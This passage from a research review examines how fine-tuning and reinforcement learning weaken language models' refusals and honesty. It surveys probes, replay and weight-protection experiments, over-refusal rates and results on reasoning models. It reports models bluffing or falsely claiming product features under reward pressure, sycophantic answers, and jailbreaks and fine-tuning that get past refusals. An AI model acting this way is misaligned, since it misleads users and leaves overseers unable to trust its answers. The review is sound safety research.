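Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions, and report that this barely affected the models' internal harmfulness signal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, also weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. They report that on harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

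Benign fine-tuning seems to work in much the same way. Cao and colleagues calculated both directions in their original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Where refusal had weakened, separation along the harmfulness direction was a median of 1.01 times its original value, compared with 0.43 times for the refusal direction.

Recognition may survive so well because safety training didn't create it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. It separately examined each layer's attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, which then processes each token individually. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve this. The study also measured how much more the MLPs raised the probability of refusal words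 for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Chat training increased this difference in all 18 pairs, and the median share that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their chat versions did. The ability to detect harm therefore seems to come mostly from learning to predict ordinary text. This weakens the capacity view's assumption that safety features are rarely useful outside safety training. It also means that a harmfulness probe that still works is little evidence that the effects of safety training have survived.

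### A readable feature may have no effect

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. A network receives three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its first neuron computes *i* + *j*, its second computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and its third copies *k*. The output uses only the second neuron. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the neurons hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

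This can happen in real networks too. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count.

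A probe's direction may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find which latents a probe relied on and which affected the model's output. Removing latents that mattered to both changed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model.

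Cao and colleagues show that the information about harm is still readable, but not that the fine-tuned model uses it. They also leave open whether the change at the template's last token causes the model to comply or only accompanies compliance.

Lee and colleagues come closer to an answer, although they trained their models on harmful examples. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced all of one layer's activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the original. Refusals returned when they did this at a deep enough layer, around the middle of the network in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusals. The fine-tuned model's later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the original model's activations. But they replaced the activations at every token, which restored the signals at both the request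 and the template, so the result can't show which one mattered.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights. Because this method acts on refusal, even restoring every refusal would not show whether the model still uses the harmfulness feature when processing the request.

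A more direct experiment would push activations along the harmfulness direction at the request's last token, by the same amount in the original and fine-tuned models. If the push made the fine-tuned model judge more requests harmful, but it refused fewer of them than the original did, the problem would probably be the link between recognising harm and refusing. If its judgements didn't change either, the feature would be readable but the model would no longer be using it. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction would help rule out the possibility that any push of that size has the same effects.

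## Does honesty fade in the same way?

Benign fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's recognition of harm intact while weakening its refusals. It might likewise weaken some parts of honesty and leave others intact, because honesty involves at least three abilities: representing whether a statement is true, representing whether the model knows the answer to a question, and speaking accordingly, by asserting what it represents as true and admitting when it doesn't know. A model that makes up facts about an invented basketball player may no longer represent the name as unfamiliar, or it may still represent it that way and answer anyway.

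### Representing what is true

The truth direction changes much less than the refusal direction when developers turn a base model into a chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and in its chat version. The two truth directions were very similar. A truth probe fitted on the base model and applied to the chat model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe fitted on the chat model itself. Across six kinds of statement, the two probes' accuracies differed by at most 4 points.

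The base and chat models' refusal directions had little in common. Removing the chat model's direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests. The difference was smaller in an intermediate version trained only on example answers, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the base model's direction was added.

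Truth features probably last because ordinary skills depend on them. A model can predict the text of an encyclopedia better if it represents which statements are true, and it needs something similar to answer exam questions or spot a mistake in a calculation. Skill training should therefore help maintain these features but do little to maintain refusal. Du and colleagues' comparison supports only part of this argument, because it covers chat training but not any skill training that follows.

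Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the rest in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, although they measured recall of facts and not truth directions. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. When the training questions covered only facts the model already knew, it ended with 96% accuracy on the other facts. When half of the training questions covered new facts, it ended with 78%, so the harm came from learning new facts rather than from practice at answering questions.

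To find out why, the researchers taught the model invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and entities with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts about realistically named entities, but stayed close to zero even after a million facts about entities with random identifiers. The overlap view predicts this difference, because an invented city with a realistic name probably activates many of the same features as a real one. If the model had been short of room, a million facts about entities with random identifiers should also have displaced old ones. The type of name also shouldn't have mattered if the model had learned to answer every question regardless of what it knew.

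Ordinary instruction data did less damage. Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered the model's accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. A model that has forgotten a fact may be wrong without being dishonest, since its answer can still match what it now represents as true.

A model can also represent different kinds of falsehood along different directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on plain true and false statements could detect sycophantic answers, in which a model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

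The chat models still had the information. In the 70-billion-parameter chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic answers detected them almost perfectly, and a single probe trained on every kind of falsehood worked on all of them. Chat training seems to have moved the representations of sycophantic answers away from those of other falsehoods, so a lie detector trained on plain facts would miss many sycophantic answers.

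The most general truth directions may also have little effect on a model's output. Pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but pushing them along a general direction made its answers slightly worse.

### Knowing what it does not know

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model became much less likely to admit that it could not answer questions in FalseQA, which includes unanswerable questions with false premises. The researchers then trained it on examples that included "I don't know" answers, and its honesty score largely recovered after about 60 gradient updates.

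Shi and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Probes retrained on the fine-tuned model did this well at every layer, and so did probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged. They conclude that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to express ignorance but leaves its underlying awareness of that ignorance intact, which parallels the routing view of harm.

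Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can have a similar effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that it could reduce a model's refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored these refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. That small loss suggests that admitting ignorance and solving problems were not competing for much of the model's capacity.

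### What a fast recovery can show

The model's quick recovery is some evidence that it still represented what it did not know. Sixty updates seem too few to teach a model the limits of its knowledge across many subjects, just as the ten safety examples that restored refusals in Guo, Chen and colleagues' models seem too few to teach refusal from scratch.

But relearning can be fast even if a feature has been lost. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a badly damaged feature might need only a small change to work again. Some distinctions are also easy to learn from scratch. To check whether that explains the fast recovery, researchers could give the same 60 updates to a model that had never learned to admit ignorance. If it improved just as quickly, the speed of recovery would not be evidence that anything had survived.

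A higher honesty score can also mean that the model declines more questions of every kind. Shi and colleagues used the F1 score as one of their measures. It combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question scores 67 out of 100.

The table shows the results of full retraining on "I don't know" examples after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. The refusal gap is the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus its rate on answerable ones.

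| Test | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining | Refusal gap before | Refusal gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 56.5 | 68.6 | 23.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Non-existent concepts (NEC) | 35.5 | 68.3 | 13.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Questions altered to be unanswerable (RefuNQ) | 32.4 | 71.2 | 17.1 points | 32.5 points |

On the first two tests, F1 rose while the model became slightly worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If the test on non-existent concepts was split evenly between the two kinds, its final scores mean the model declined about 98% of unanswerable questions and 89% of answerable ones. The model clearly got better at telling them apart only on the third test.

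Shi and colleagues' own method restored honesty better. They copied the original values back into about a fifth of the model's parameters, choosing neurons that mattered for honesty but not much for the new task, and then adjusted those neurons to work with the rest of the network. Across five tests, the average refusal gap rose from 31 to 43 points. Restoring randomly chosen neurons with the same adjustment raised it to 36, so some of the gain didn't depend on finding the right neurons. Copying back old weights could restore a feature even if it had been lost, so the main evidence that the feature survived comes from the probes.

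### Claims that stop following the facts

Models can also make false claims about information they have just received. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop, where an assistant could see product details that the customer could not. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", meaning speech made without regard for its truth. The study compared Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here rewarded answers that satisfied the user.

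In the experiment, the cheapest product either had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it did not, and in 20.9% of cases where the assistant had no information. After RLHF, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The association between the information given to the assistant and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

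The model's internal belief changed less. To estimate it, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

This measure of belief is weaker evidence than a probe, because it also depends on the model's output. RLHF may have taught the model to mislead customers in conversation without affecting how it answers multiple-choice questions. Still, the model could recover the relevant fact when asked in another way. The reward favoured pleasing the customer, which explains the false claims better than a lack of room in the model does.

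### When a reward teaches bluffing

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when a reward will have this effect. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a computer can check. Nothing checks the answer "correct", so it always earns a reward *b*, even when the program has a bug. The answer "buggy" earns a reward *r* if the program does fail on the supplied input, which happens with probability *p*.

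On a buggy program, an honest attempt therefore earns *pr* on average, while a bluff earns *b* every time. The researchers trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the average. In the simplest analysis, honesty survives if

*pr* / *b* > 1

If *p* is 0.77 and a bluff earns 0.6, for example, a successful honest answer has to earn more than 0.78.

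Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The answer "it follows" earned *b* even without a valid proof, while "it does not follow" earned *r* only if the model correctly listed everything that did follow. Other experiments tested two code models and a model that could decline to answer mathematics problems. Across seven combinations of model and task, honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1.

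When the ratio started just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. With one version of the puzzles and a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Practice had raised the model's success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. A control condition rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improving did not increase the model's reward in this condition, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

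These results are hard to explain with the capacity view, because honesty survived under one reward and collapsed under the other even though the model, the puzzles and the number of updates were the same.

Overlap did contribute, because strengthening the answer "correct" for correct programs also strengthens it for buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is therefore *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ measures this spillover and *p* gives more weight to programs on which the model's answer is still unsettled. In the two code models, an update on correct programs changed the answer on buggy programs about 0.9 to 1.0 times as much as an update on other buggy programs did. The spillover shrinks as the model's answers for correct programs become settled, so honesty can dip early in training and then recover.

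One code model was trained only on buggy programs, which removed the spillover. After ten updates, it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct programs. But it also increasingly called correct programs buggy. It recognised 80% of them as correct before this training, 42% after ten updates and none after 30. A model can therefore quickly learn to give an honest-sounding answer without learning when it applies, which is another reason to be cautious about fast recovery.

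### What the frozen probe found

To find out whether models that bluffed still represented the truth, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. Initially, the probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions on the easier puzzles with 99% accuracy. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99.

With its original cut-off, however, the probe now labelled 55% to 98% of invalid conclusions as valid. Their scores had moved towards those of valid conclusions but mostly remained lower. Cao and colleagues saw a similar shift in harmful requests at the template's last token. Bottman and Oblomkov also read activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, so the score may partly reflect the upcoming answer. The distinction between true and false conclusions survived, but the probe does not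 show whether the model still used it.

A refit probe's accuracy would not have shown whether the direction had moved. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an example from Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*. Nabi compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a version that someone else had trained using GRPO. A newly fitted probe perfectly distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions in each version, but the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions averaged only about 0.45.

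This result concerns the type of question, not truth. A simple classifier using only the words in each question had an AUROC of 0.99, so there were many easy ways to tell the types apart. Nabi also did not carry out the GRPO training, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the rotation.

### Traces left by the training itself

A probe that improves after fine-tuning may be detecting the fine-tuning rather than honesty. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers ("honest") and the other on plausible wrong ones ("dishonest"). Before this training, probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, probes distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly.

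Zolfaghari also trained pairs of models on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty, and probes could tell those apart almost perfectly too. Fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations whatever the data contain, so the earlier result does not show that training sharpened the models' representation of honesty.

Zolfaghari found that this trace had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the supposed honesty direction, and took this as evidence that the two were largely separate. But the low similarity is weak evidence that the direction represents honesty, because two different pairs of training runs could leave traces along different directions even if neither trace had anything to do with honesty. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. Pushing activations along the probe's direction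 often produced garbled text, so this test did not show whether the direction affected honesty.

Shi and colleagues' probes, like Bottman and Oblomkov's, avoid the problem of training traces because they compare different questions within the same model. The probes could still rely on how the questions are worded. Bottman and Oblomkov reduced this risk by making each false puzzle from a true one, with a single term changed in one rule. The wording of FalseQA questions varies more, so a probe could learn how false premises are usually worded without detecting whether the model knows the answer.

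## What happens when tasks are learned one after another

The capacity view is about models that learn many skills, but most of the experiments so far trained each model on a single dataset. Training one model on several tasks in turn and measuring its safety after each one is a closer test. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), aligned models that learned the tasks of the TRACE benchmark in sequence lost some general ability, followed instructions less well and became less safe. Part of the forgetting in such experiments is recoverable, according to the survey, because training has disturbed how the model approaches a task without removing the knowledge it needs.

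The three views disagree about whether the number of skills drives such a decline, and whether preventing it costs skill.

### Three tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks from TRACE (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six orders. They used 5,000 examples per task and rank-16 LoRA. After each task, they merged the LoRA update into the weights and gave the model 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, in per cent, after the first, second and third task.

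| Order of tasks | Mistral (52.1 before training) | Llama (5.8 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
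| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| Mean | 64.3 → 70.8 → 68.7 | 23.2 → 29.7 → 33.5 |

All twelve sequences left the model less safe than it was at the start. In the first row, Mistral's harmful compliance rose with every task. In the second row, it rose to 72.9%, then fell to 57.9% when the model learned to write code, within six points of its starting rate. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was much less affected, with its rate rising from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

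Most of the damage came from the first task. On average, it raised harmful compliance by 12 points for Mistral and 17 for Llama, while the third task lowered it by 2 points for Mistral and raised it by 4 for Llama. If new skills were using up a fixed capacity, we would expect little damage until that capacity ran out and more afterward. Llama still complied with only a third of harmful requests at the end, so a ceiling on compliance can't explain why its later increases were smaller.

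### The last task matters more than the count

How often the models complied with harmful requests at the end of a sequence depended heavily on which task came last. Compliance averaged 75% for Mistral and 48% for Llama when science questions came last, 68% and 31% when summaries did, and 63% and 22% when code did.

Training on code raised harmful compliance when it came first and lowered it in all four sequences that ended with it. Wherever code came in the sequence, Mistral's rate afterwards was between 58% and 67%, and Llama's was between 20% and 30%. Code training therefore seems to move a model towards a particular level of harmful compliance instead of raising it by a fixed amount. The code examples taught nothing about harm, so the falls are very unlikely to have come from rebuilding a lost harm detector. The judge counted only harmful answers, so some of the fall may have occurred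 because answers had become too poor to count as harmful.

Science questions had a different effect in Llama. They raised harmful compliance by less than 5 points when they came first, but the rate reached 35% to 39% when they came second and 43% to 52% when they came last. This is the study's best evidence that damage from different tasks can accumulate. Earlier tasks may have weakened refusal before the test showed it. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's weights moved towards those of a harmful model before the first model's safety score collapsed.

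Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained both models on code alone, splitting 5,000 examples into three stages. Harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. Training on three different tasks, with three times as much data, had raised it by an average of 16.6 points in Mistral and 27.7 in Llama. Training on one skill in three stages was therefore about as harmful as training on three skills, even though three skills should need more new features. The code-only results come from one run per model.

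An earlier study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2024), compared training models on safety and then a skill with training them in the reverse order. Safety suffered more when the skill came second. The models had the same amount to learn either way, which again suggests that recency caused the difference.

The choice of training examples also affects how safe a model remains. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models in turn on everyday instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 36.7% of harmful requests when trained on all the examples. The rate was 10.2% when it was trained on only a fifth of each batch, chosen for having middling gradients. A random fifth gave 31.1%, so the benefit did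 not come just from using less data. Average task performance was 60.9% with the selected examples and 59.1% with all of them.

The model thus learned the same four skills about equally well with less than a third of the harmful compliance. Among the everyday instructions, the high-gradient examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with mid-sized gradients. A chat model normally writes at length, so training on such examples pulls it strongly away from its usual way of answering. Short answers might help explain why science questions did so much damage at the end of a sequence, but not why they did so little at the start.

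### How much the results vary between runs

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on everyday instructions, repeating each run on the same data with five random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Even a single fine-tuned model gave different results when the researchers repeated the test, because they sampled its answers at random.

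With 240 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, not counting differences between training runs, so small gaps in the table of task orders mean little. The larger patterns look more reliable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, and the final rates had standard deviations of only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. The ranking of last tasks also stayed the same with a second seed for Mistral, although the gap between science and code shrank from 13 points to 8.

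Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning is harmful in itself. They had a model answer the training questions, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on answers written by people, so most of the harm comes from the new content or format. The result doesn't favour any one explanation, because training a model on its own answers requires no new features and also requires little change in how it responds.

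### Replaying safety examples

A direct way to test whether safety and skills compete is to keep teaching both. Replay does this by mixing a small set of earlier examples into later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 training examples for each task. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer.

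They used the stored examples in two ways. In the first, exposure, the model trains on the stored answers just as it trains on the new task. In the second, distillation, it learns to reproduce the original model's logits on those examples, which are the scores it gives to every possible next token. The full training loss was

*L* = (loss on the new task) + β × (loss on the stored answers) + α × (squared difference from the original logits)

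Setting β to 1 turns on exposure, and setting α to 1 turns on distillation. The researchers measured over-refusal on 500 difficult prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives averages over three of the six task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
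| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With exposure | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay cut harmful compliance to about 1% in both Mistral and Llama, and barely affected how well they learned new skills. On a scale from 0 to 100, Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 to 53.2 with replay and to 54.1 without it. Llama's rose from 7.3 to 53.4 with replay and to 52.8 without it. Models trained with replay also forgot their earlier tasks slightly less.

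This is hard to reconcile with a strict capacity limit, at least for models of this size learning three tasks. If the models had no spare capacity, restoring refusal should have displaced something, plausibly the newly learned skills. The researchers had also restricted how much the weights could change. Each LoRA correction contained about 13.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's total, which was enough for the model to learn a task and keep refusing.

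The experiment still doesn't measure capacity directly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not vary the rank of the corrections or the number of stored examples, and they did not test general knowledge, so replay could have displaced some other ability. A more direct test would reduce the rank until the model could no longer both learn the task and refuse, then check which of the two it failed to do.

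Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, obtained similar results with only one task after safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B to be safe, then taught it school mathematics. Afterwards it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% when they used distillation with 250 stored examples. The model scored 22.0% on the mathematics test with distillation and 24.8% without, but the test had only 500 problems, so the gap could easily be chance.

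Distillation looks much better here than it did for Mistral because it preserves whatever the original model does. Alssum and colleagues started from a model they had just made safe, while the original Mistral already complied with half of the harmful requests.

The paper also tests a method that stores no safety examples and instead trains the model to keep its final activations on the mathematics problems close to those of the safe model. Harmful compliance was 2.7%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 20.4%. Limiting how much the model changed on ordinary problems was enough to preserve most refusals, which suggests that the original training disrupted refusal as a side effect of changing how the model responds in general.

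Replay does not always work this well. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety through later fine-tuning. It attributes this to models refusing many different requests with the same stock phrase, which is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite.

### What over-refusal leaves open

With exposure, Mistral refused two thirds of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. It might have become worse at telling difficult cases apart and started refusing anything that sounded alarming. If so, a defender of the capacity view could argue that only a crude version of refusal fits alongside the new skills. Or the model might distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before but have a lower threshold for refusing.

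OR-Bench also contains harmful prompts, so we can roughly compare these explanations. The original Mistral gave no harmful answer to 57% of the harmful prompts and refused 13% of the harmless ones. After training with exposure, those figures rose to 98% and 66%. If we count every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal, and assume that the inclination to refuse follows bell curves of equal width, the harmful and harmless prompts were 1.3 standard deviations apart in the original model and 1.6 apart after training. A lower threshold for refusing can therefore explain the extra refusals without the model having become worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

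Training without replay moved Llama's threshold the other way. It complied with 29% of the harmful prompts, up from 4%, but refused only 12% of the harmless ones, down from 72%. By the same calculation, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose from 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. If Llama were losing its ability to detect harm, the separation should have fallen. In Mistral, training without replay reduced the separation from 1.3 to about 1.1, so Mistral may have become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

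The mix of stored examples also affects the threshold. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both kinds of replay on two task orders, using 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples instead of 350 and 150. Over-refusal fell from 59% to 48% in one order and from 65% to 50% in the other, while harmful compliance rose by 6 points and 1 point, respectively. But over-refusal remained far above the original 13%, and no version of replay produced a model that refused nearly all harmful requests, answered nearly all harmless ones and also learned the three tasks.

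### Preserving the refusal direction did not predict safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed each model's refusal direction after every task and compared it with the original. In Mistral, the direction rotated about as much in the safest version of the model as in the least safe one. Exposure gave a final cosine similarity of 0.72 and harmful compliance of 1.0%, while training without replay gave 0.74 and 69.6%. Distillation barely changed the direction, with a similarity of 0.98, but harmful compliance was still 46.7%.

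Preserving the direction can still be useful. When distillation kept it in place, both models behaved much like their originals, which is good if the original was safe. Asif and Amiri's protection of the refusal directions may have worked for the same reason. But researchers can't tell from rotation alone whether safety has improved or declined.

In Llama, exposure also made refusal depend less on the direction. Removing the direction from the original model's activations eliminated 69% of its refusals of harmful requests. After training with exposure, removing the newly computed direction eliminated only 6%, even though the model refused almost every harmful request. The researchers used one fixed layer, so refusal may have come to depend on another layer, a different direction or several directions.

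### Protecting directions in the weights

Replay teaches safety again during each task, whereas Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tried to stop new tasks from damaging it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages truthfulness, freedom from social bias and the refusal rate on harmful requests. Under ordinary LoRA training, it fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code.

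Their method first uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the model's answers to those examples. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of this sensitivity. During training, the method removes most of each update's component along these directions and penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. After training on each domain, it tests the model's refusals, briefly retrains the model on safety examples if refusals have declined too far, and updates the list of protected directions.

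The full method gave a final safety score of 85.2 and an average score on the three domains of 61.4, compared with 62.7 under ordinary training. Most of the safety improvement came from protecting the directions, which gave a safety score of 82.4 without the penalty and retraining. General knowledge hardly changed either way. Scores on the MMLU exam were 46.1 originally, 44.8 after ordinary training and 45.7 with the full method.

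The safety score is hard to interpret. To average 91.4, the original model would need at least 74 on truthfulness, even with perfect scores on the other two parts. The fine-tuned models of Bach and colleagues scored only about 40 on the same truthfulness test, though it may have been scored differently. Guo, Wu and Yiu also use 91.4 as the original model's refusal rate, so the safety score may mostly reflect refusals.

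They did not measure over-refusal, which a related method, Safe LoRA, can increase. Safe LoRA adjusts weight changes after training to fit directions associated with alignment. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Llama, harmful compliance fell from 38% to 20%, but over-refusal rose from 11% to 44%.

Protecting certain directions in the weights can work if safety is especially sensitive to them and the model can learn new skills mostly without them. The method's success is therefore compatible with the work of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no directions that served safety alone. The method's results suggest that the new skills did use the protected directions to some extent. The domain score fell to 58.3 when the method blocked every update along them, and recovered to 60.8 when it let part of each update through in layers that mattered less for safety. The overlap view predicts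 this kind of loss.

Another method kept the tasks apart by letting each new task change the weights only in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. It gave safety no special protection, and the safety score still fell to 48.7. As with Asif and Amiri's penalty, protecting random directions instead would be a useful control.

Springer and colleagues argued that protecting a fixed set of directions would fail because training can later move towards sensitive directions that it avoids at first. When Guo, Wu and Yiu stopped updating the protected directions between domains, the safety score was 80.1, compared with 85.2 with updates. The original directions had therefore become somewhat outdated but still gave most of the protection.

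Two other results differ from those of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Task order hardly mattered, as ordinary training produced final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Mixing in 10% safety data raised the final score to only 64.8, although a similar proportion of stored examples had almost eliminated harmful compliance in the replay experiment. The two studies used different tasks, safety examples and measures, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

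### Sequences that are still short

Three tasks may be too few to use up a model's spare capacity. Guo, Wu and Yiu extended the sequence to five domains by adding finance and general science. After all five, the safety score was 24.9 under ordinary training and 81.6 with their method.

With protection, the model lost about two points per domain. At that rate, it would take about 24 domains to lose as much as ordinary training lost in three. The researchers warn that a long enough sequence could eventually leave too few unprotected directions for new tasks. They saw no sign of this, since the number of protected directions stayed at about eight per layer. Training a model on several dozen different tasks in sequence, and testing skill, refusal and over-refusal after each, would show whether the loss stays gradual or speeds up as tasks accumulate.

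## Does training for reasoning cost safety, and safety cost reasoning?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually make one from an existing language model, by fine-tuning it on worked solutions from a stronger model or by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The gain in skill can be large, which makes reasoning models a good test of the capacity view. If a model has no spare capacity, learning to reason should make it less safe, and making it safe again should weaken its reasoning.

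### What long chains of thought do to refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, compared the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct with three reasoning models built from it. The chat model answered 40.4% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA correctly and complied with 16.7% of harmful requests. The reasoning models scored 49.5%, 55.6% and 58.6% on GPQA and complied with 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4% of harmful requests, respectively. Models with higher GPQA scores complied more often, as the capacity view predicts. But there were only three reasoning models, and they also learned from different data.

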